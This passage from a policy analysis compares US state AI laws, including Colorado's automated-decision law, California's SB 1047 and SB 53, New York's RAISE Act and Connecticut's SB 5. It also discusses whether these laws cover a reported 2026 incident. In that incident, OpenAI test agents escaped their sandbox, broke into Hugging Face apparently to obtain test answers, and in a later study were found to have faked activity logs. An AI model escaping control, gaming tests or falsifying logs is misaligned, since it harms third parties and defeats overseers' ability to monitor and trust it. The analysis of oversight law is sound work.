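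The change in coverage is harder to judge. Rice thinks "materially influence" sets a higher bar than "substantial factor", because an output must affect the decision, not just be capable of affecting it. But EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay endorsed the new definition in EPIC's *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations* (July 2026). The law no longer covers legal services, and it exempts most health care organizations except as employers. Future of Privacy Forum reads the employment provisions as covering only hiring, which is doubtful because the law also mentions employees, compensation and decisions that terminate an opportunity. EPIC and its partners asked the attorney general to name layoffs and promotion tracks as examples.

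Enforcement changed less than the duties did. Critics got rid of the presumption they disliked, but only because the duty of care it was attached to disappeared too. The old defense for cured violations gave a company a reason to look for its own mistakes. Under the new law, a company can wait until the attorney general finds a violation, and then has 60 days to fix it. The attorney general can skip the 60-day period if the violation was knowing or repeated, or if it can't be cured. Fines can reach $20,000 per violation, according to National Law Review.

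The attorney general's greater loss is information, because companies no longer have to report discrimination they discover or write the assessments that an investigator could have asked to see. Legislators also gave the office only $46,190 and 0.4 of a staff position for the first fiscal year. The duties apply for just half of that year and are fewer than those in Maryland's SB 936, for which that state's attorney general had wanted up to 11 people. Even so, the funding falls far short of what Consumer Reports had proposed as an alternative to private lawsuits.

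### Discrimination claims that survive

An applicant cannot sue an employer for failing to send a notice. But the new ADMT law preserves existing rights, including those under the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, consumer protection law and product liability law. EPIC and its partners add Title VII, the federal ban on employment discrimination, to this list. An employer cannot defend against claims under any of these laws by showing that it complied with the ADMT law or that software made the decision.

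The law also partly settles the old question of whether vendors are liable for discrimination. Developers and deployers may both be liable under state anti-discrimination law, with fault divided according to their share in the violation. A developer is responsible only if the customer used the product as the developer had intended, advertised or agreed. Contracts that shift a company's own liability for discrimination to the other party are generally void, which limits a large vendor's ability to make its customers pay. These rules partly satisfy the coalition's wish to hold sellers of discriminatory tools responsible.

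Winning such a case remains difficult. EPIC and its partners argued that without detailed disclosures, people would have to prove both that software had judged them and how it had affected the result. The new notices help with the first problem, but they don't cover how the tool treats different groups, which an applicant usually needs to know to show that a neutral-looking ranking had a discriminatory effect. The impact assessments might have contained that evidence. Without them, an applicant may have to sue and demand the employer's data before knowing whether they have a case.

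### The xAI suit and the suspension of enforcement

On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block the 2024 Act. xAI (2026) argued that the Act violated the First Amendment by trying to "embed the State's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems". The US Justice Department joined the case, its first court action against a state AI law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. The department based its argument on equal protection. According to Gibson's summary in *xAI v. Weiser* (2026), it argued that AI outputs will inevitably differ between groups, so companies that fear liability will adjust their systems by race or sex to remove the differences.

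Both arguments were aimed mainly at the rules on algorithmic discrimination, which SB 26-189 repealed, so EPIC thought some or all of the claims might be moot. But federal officials still singled out the already repealed Colorado law in a July 2026 proposal, Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

On April 27 a magistrate judge granted a joint request from xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser to suspend enforcement. The US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) bars the attorney general from investigating or penalizing violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's coming request for an injunction. The order also covers any law that replaced the 2024 Act in the 2026 legislative session, which includes SB 26-189. xAI has until 28 days after the state adopts final rules to request the injunction.

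Mills reported that the suspension was still in force in October. The new duties begin on January 1, 2027, and a ruling before then is unlikely because the rules are due by the same date. Companies will then have legal duties that nobody can enforce, and the order permanently shields them from enforcement over violations during that period. The suspension is the clearest evidence for the critics' view of exclusive enforcement, since the attorney general could agree to suspend the whole law because no one else had the power to enforce it. A private right of action would have let applicants and tenants bring their own cases, unless xAI had won a ruling against the law itself.

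### The October 2026 rulemaking

Weiser's office proposed rules in August, revised them on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay called the proposal a positive step, but Kara Williams of EPIC testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". In July the three groups had asked that the affected person's view, not the company's, determine whether an outcome was adverse. They also wanted the rules to make clear that an employer who asks ChatGPT to score applicants is covered, even though ChatGPT is not sold for that purpose.

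The US Chamber of Commerce thought the draft went too far, objecting mainly to a new presumption, this time against companies. Under the October draft, software is presumed to have materially influenced a decision if its output concerned the person, the decision-maker saw it, and the decision matched it. Writing for the Chamber, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this confuses correlation with causation. A careful recruiter may agree with a good tool after judging the applicants independently.

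That is true, but the employer can rebut the presumption with evidence of such an independent review, and is the only party likely to have that evidence. In the earlier example of a recruiter who approves a tool's top 20 applicants unchanged, the employer would have to show that the ranking had not mattered. Critics had wanted this kind of definition in Virginia.

The Chamber also opposed making companies name each source of personal data, including data brokers, and asked that they disclose only categories of sources. It said that companies with many vendors might be unable to trace every source, and that disclosure could expose trade secrets or help fraudsters. But an applicant told only that the data came from "public records" would not know which database contains the mistake. A rule could require companies to name the company that supplied the data to them directly, which the Chamber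 suggested as a fallback.

Finally, the Chamber wanted at least twelve months between publication of the rules and the first obligations. Other business groups at the hearing also asked for more time, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Weiser's office had kept the January date but promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. The Chamber replied that this promise would not bind the office later. The court's order protects companies more firmly than the promise does, at least for violations in the first weeks of 2027.

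## California and New York: the frontier risks the bills left out

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, the day Colorado's new duties begin, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A company like OpenAI may have to comply with both laws. Colorado's applies when software influences a decision about someone's job, loan or home, while New York's applies to companies that have trained one of the most capable AI models, whatever people use the model for.

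AI safety advocates wanted laws like New York's. A model that helps someone build a biological weapon, attacks computer networks or escapes its developer's control triggers none of the duties in the Colorado template. If an employer uses the same model to rank job applicants, the template applies, but it mainly addresses discrimination in the ranking. The employer would have no reason to consider in its impact assessment whether the model could also break into a bank's computer systems.

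The discrimination bills left out frontier risks because of their purpose, not because of a drafting mistake. Safety groups tried to address those risks with separate bills. Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored California's SB 53 with Economic Security California Action, according to a California Legislature bill analysis.

### How the laws compare

The frontier laws identify the most capable models partly by whether training them took more than 10^26 (100 trillion trillion) arithmetic operations.

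| | Colorado's 2024 Act | California's SB 1047 | California's SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | AI is a substantial factor in a consequential decision | Training above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | Training above 10^26 operations | Same as SB 1047 | Same as SB 53 |
| Regulated companies | Developers and deployers | Developers; some data center operators | Developers, with most duties on those earning over $500 million a year | Developers | Same as SB 53 |
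| Harm threshold | Any unlawful discrimination | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Over 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage | Same as SB 53 |
| Main safeguards | Reasonable care, impact assessments, notices, appeals | Reasonable care, safety protocol, shutdown capability, yearly outside audit | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days | Safety protocol, "appropriate" safeguards, incident reports within 72 hours | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
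| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | Department of Financial Services, with lower penalties |
| Status | Replaced in May 2026 | Vetoed in September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Amended before it took effect | Takes effect in January 2027 |

SB 1047 would have set penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train a model, and up to 30 percent for later violations, according to the law firm Pillsbury. For the cheapest model the bill covered, that would have been $10 million and $30 million. The original RAISE Act capped penalties at the same dollar amounts, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

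### What the later laws dropped

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both California bills. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required a developer, before training a model covered by the bill, to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut down every copy the developer controlled, and write a safety protocol clear enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to keep the model from posing an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", and could not have released a model that posed such a risk. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to assess whether customers intended to train a covered model.

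Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Mission Local, a news site, reported that eight California members of Congress had told him the concerns behind it were "hypothetical". In his veto message, quoted in an analysis for the California Assembly, Newsom agreed that California should act before a catastrophe but said regulation should rest on empirical study of what AI systems can do. He also warned that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public false confidence. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a related criticism, that a fixed threshold might miss smaller models that became dangerous through more efficient training.

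SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, dropped the duty of reasonable care, the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, the shutdown requirement, the audits and the checks on computing customers. In the law's opening findings, which aren't binding, legislators still wrote that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

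The remaining requirements are mostly about disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must follow it. The law sets no standard for the framework, so a company can limit its obligations under it by promising little. Colorado's critics had made much the same complaint about letting employers choose their own tests for bias. However, SB 53 does prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protect whistleblowers, and it requires the framework to cover the company's internal use of its models.

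The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument against prescribing particular safeguards, but a less persuasive one against audits, which would check whether a company had kept its own promises. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) pointed out that without audits, enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

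New York's legislature passed a stronger bill in June 2025, sponsored by Alex Bores. As Salib (2025) summarized it in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, the bill mainly required developers to publish a safety protocol and implement "appropriate" safeguards against unreasonable risks of disaster. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amend it. In her memorandum, Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

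The March 2026 amendments replaced much of the text of New York's law with California's, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* explains. California's text contains no general duty to implement appropriate safeguards. New York kept its faster deadline for reporting incidents and gave a new office in the Department of Financial Services the power to write rules. Neither state requires independent audits, but Illinois added that requirement in a similar 2026 law, SB 315, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

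Safety advocates and Colorado's critics both asked for outside audits and mostly failed to get them, but they did not necessarily agree about private lawsuits. Salib, a law professor who defended SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, considered the absence of such suits an advantage because it protected companies from vexatious litigation. Labor and consumer groups considered the same omission one of the worst flaws in Colorado's law. Part of the reason is that a rejected applicant has a personal loss to sue over, while usually nobody has one before a catastrophe happens.

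### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find the answers to their test. Colorado's 2024 Act would not have applied even if it had been in force, because the agents made no decision about anyone's access to work, credit or housing. The event supports the safety advocates' claim that the discrimination bills failed to cover a real danger.

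SB 53, the law meant to cover that danger, also performed poorly in this case. It requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The public learned of the break-in because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it.

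*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the definition clause by clause. Most of the categories require that someone has already been hurt or a catastrophe has already happened. An analysis for the California Assembly shows that late amendments narrowed some of them to incidents causing actual harm. The only category that could fit covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to provoke it, and it must show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

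KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the text better, because the exclusion applies to tests designed to elicit deception and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Evidence of deception also grew after Snow testified. Mission Local reported that a late-August study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

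That leaves the requirement of increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest to meet because the break-in caused limited financial harm and no injuries. The state could reasonably have found that the incident met it, since the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control. But a company shouldn't have to settle this question before it knows whether to file a report. Even when one is required, a report under SB 53 needs little more than the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies.

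Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in, and the bill's text supports this claim fairly well. A reportable incident could be a model acting on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of the controls on it. Neither required deception or injury. But the incident still had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have raised a version of the same objection. The bill's ban on risky uses would have helped less because it exempted the "reasonable evaluation" of a model, so the state would have had to argue that this evaluation was not reasonable.

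Audits might have made more difference. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have let the state start setting up mandatory audits and required companies to take further measures against a loss of control. Nobody can know whether an auditor would have noticed the weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment. But the outside investigation shows the disadvantage of relying on a company's permission. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, could examine only 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been.

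New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force. It defines a critical safety incident the same way California's law does, so a similar break-in in 2027 would raise the same doubts in New York, with a shorter deadline. OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### California's suit against OpenAI

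On November 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the break-in. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws that apply to many kinds of business, California's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported that OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

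SB 53 may still matter to the case because the complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. If those policies were part of its published framework, breaking them would violate SB 53, and the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices. Under that law, Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, far below SB 53's maximum, along with court orders and any profits from the alleged violations, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

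The suit shows that a state can act against dangerous testing without a special AI law, but only after something has gone wrong. It also contains the best evidence for broader incident reporting. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

### Replies to the safety critique

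Supporters of the discrimination bills can answer that the harm those bills address is already common. Stuart Savelkoul of the teachers' union AFT Connecticut testified in 2026 that AI was already affecting the workplace. No frontier model has yet caused a disaster of the size the frontier laws describe. The Hugging Face break-in exposed five customer datasets and injured nobody, and one biased hiring tool could do more direct harm to the people it rejects.

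Still, the break-in makes it hard to dismiss loss of control as science fiction, as some opponents of SB 1047 did. Legislators trying to prevent rare disasters also can't wait until many people have been harmed. The discrimination happening now is a good reason to pass bills like Colorado's, but it doesn't follow that states should leave frontier models unregulated.

States can also pass both kinds of law. The two have different triggers and impose different duties, so a company can comply with both. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's AB 2930, has been involved with both kinds, as Bores has. At the August hearing on the break-in, she said it was "unclear" whether anyone was complying with SB 53. But legislators have limited time and political capital, and companies can lobby against both kinds of bill at once.

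Another objection, which is partly right, is that the catastrophe thresholds are too high for the frontier laws to matter. SB 53 sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Developers must plan for the *risk* of harm on that scale, so the duty to have a framework applies long before anyone dies. The high threshold weakens incident reporting much more. Arnold and Llerena called it "an exceptionally high bar" for such a basic requirement, and noted that the public would hardly need a report to learn of a disaster that large.

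Dean Ball, a policy writer who had also criticized SB 1047, thought the discrimination bills were more burdensome. In the newsletter Hyperdimensional in January 2025, Ball called Capriglione's first Texas bill, HB 1709, much more aggressive than SB 1047. Both bills required reasonable care, but SB 1047 required it only of developers of models costing over $100 million, and only for harms above $500 million. HB 1709 required it of developers, distributors and most business users of AI, whatever the model's cost. It would also have created a regulator with broad power to write ethical standards.

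Ball was right about the number of companies affected but exaggerated some of the examples. Ball claimed that an employer would need an impact assessment for software that scheduled interviews. The Texas bill covered an output only if it was likely to change the decision and counted for more than any other factor, and scheduling software rarely meets that test. SB 1047 also required more of the few companies it covered, because they had to be able to shut a model down and the Texas bill had no such requirement. Ball's comparison is about the burden of regulation and does not address the safety advocates' concerns, because even the broad Texas bill left most catastrophic misuse of AI outside its reasonable-care duty.

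### Connecticut combines the two

The March 2026 committee version of Connecticut's SB 5 required employers to disclose when automated systems were a substantial factor in decisions such as hiring and firing. It also protected employees of frontier developers from retaliation for reporting potentially dangerous activities, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026). Such protection is useful because, without audits, employees may be the only people able to tell the state that a company is ignoring its own safety rules. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

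Connecticut Voices for Children, an advocacy group, supported the bill and praised both parts, but found weaknesses in each. It wanted people harmed by violations to be able to sue. It also considered the bar for "catastrophic risk" extremely high and asked for more risk tiers, modeled on the European Union's AI Act. If an employee's protection depends on meeting that bar, an engineer who saw agents escape from a test and break into another company, with no deaths and modest losses, might not know whether the law protected them for reporting it.
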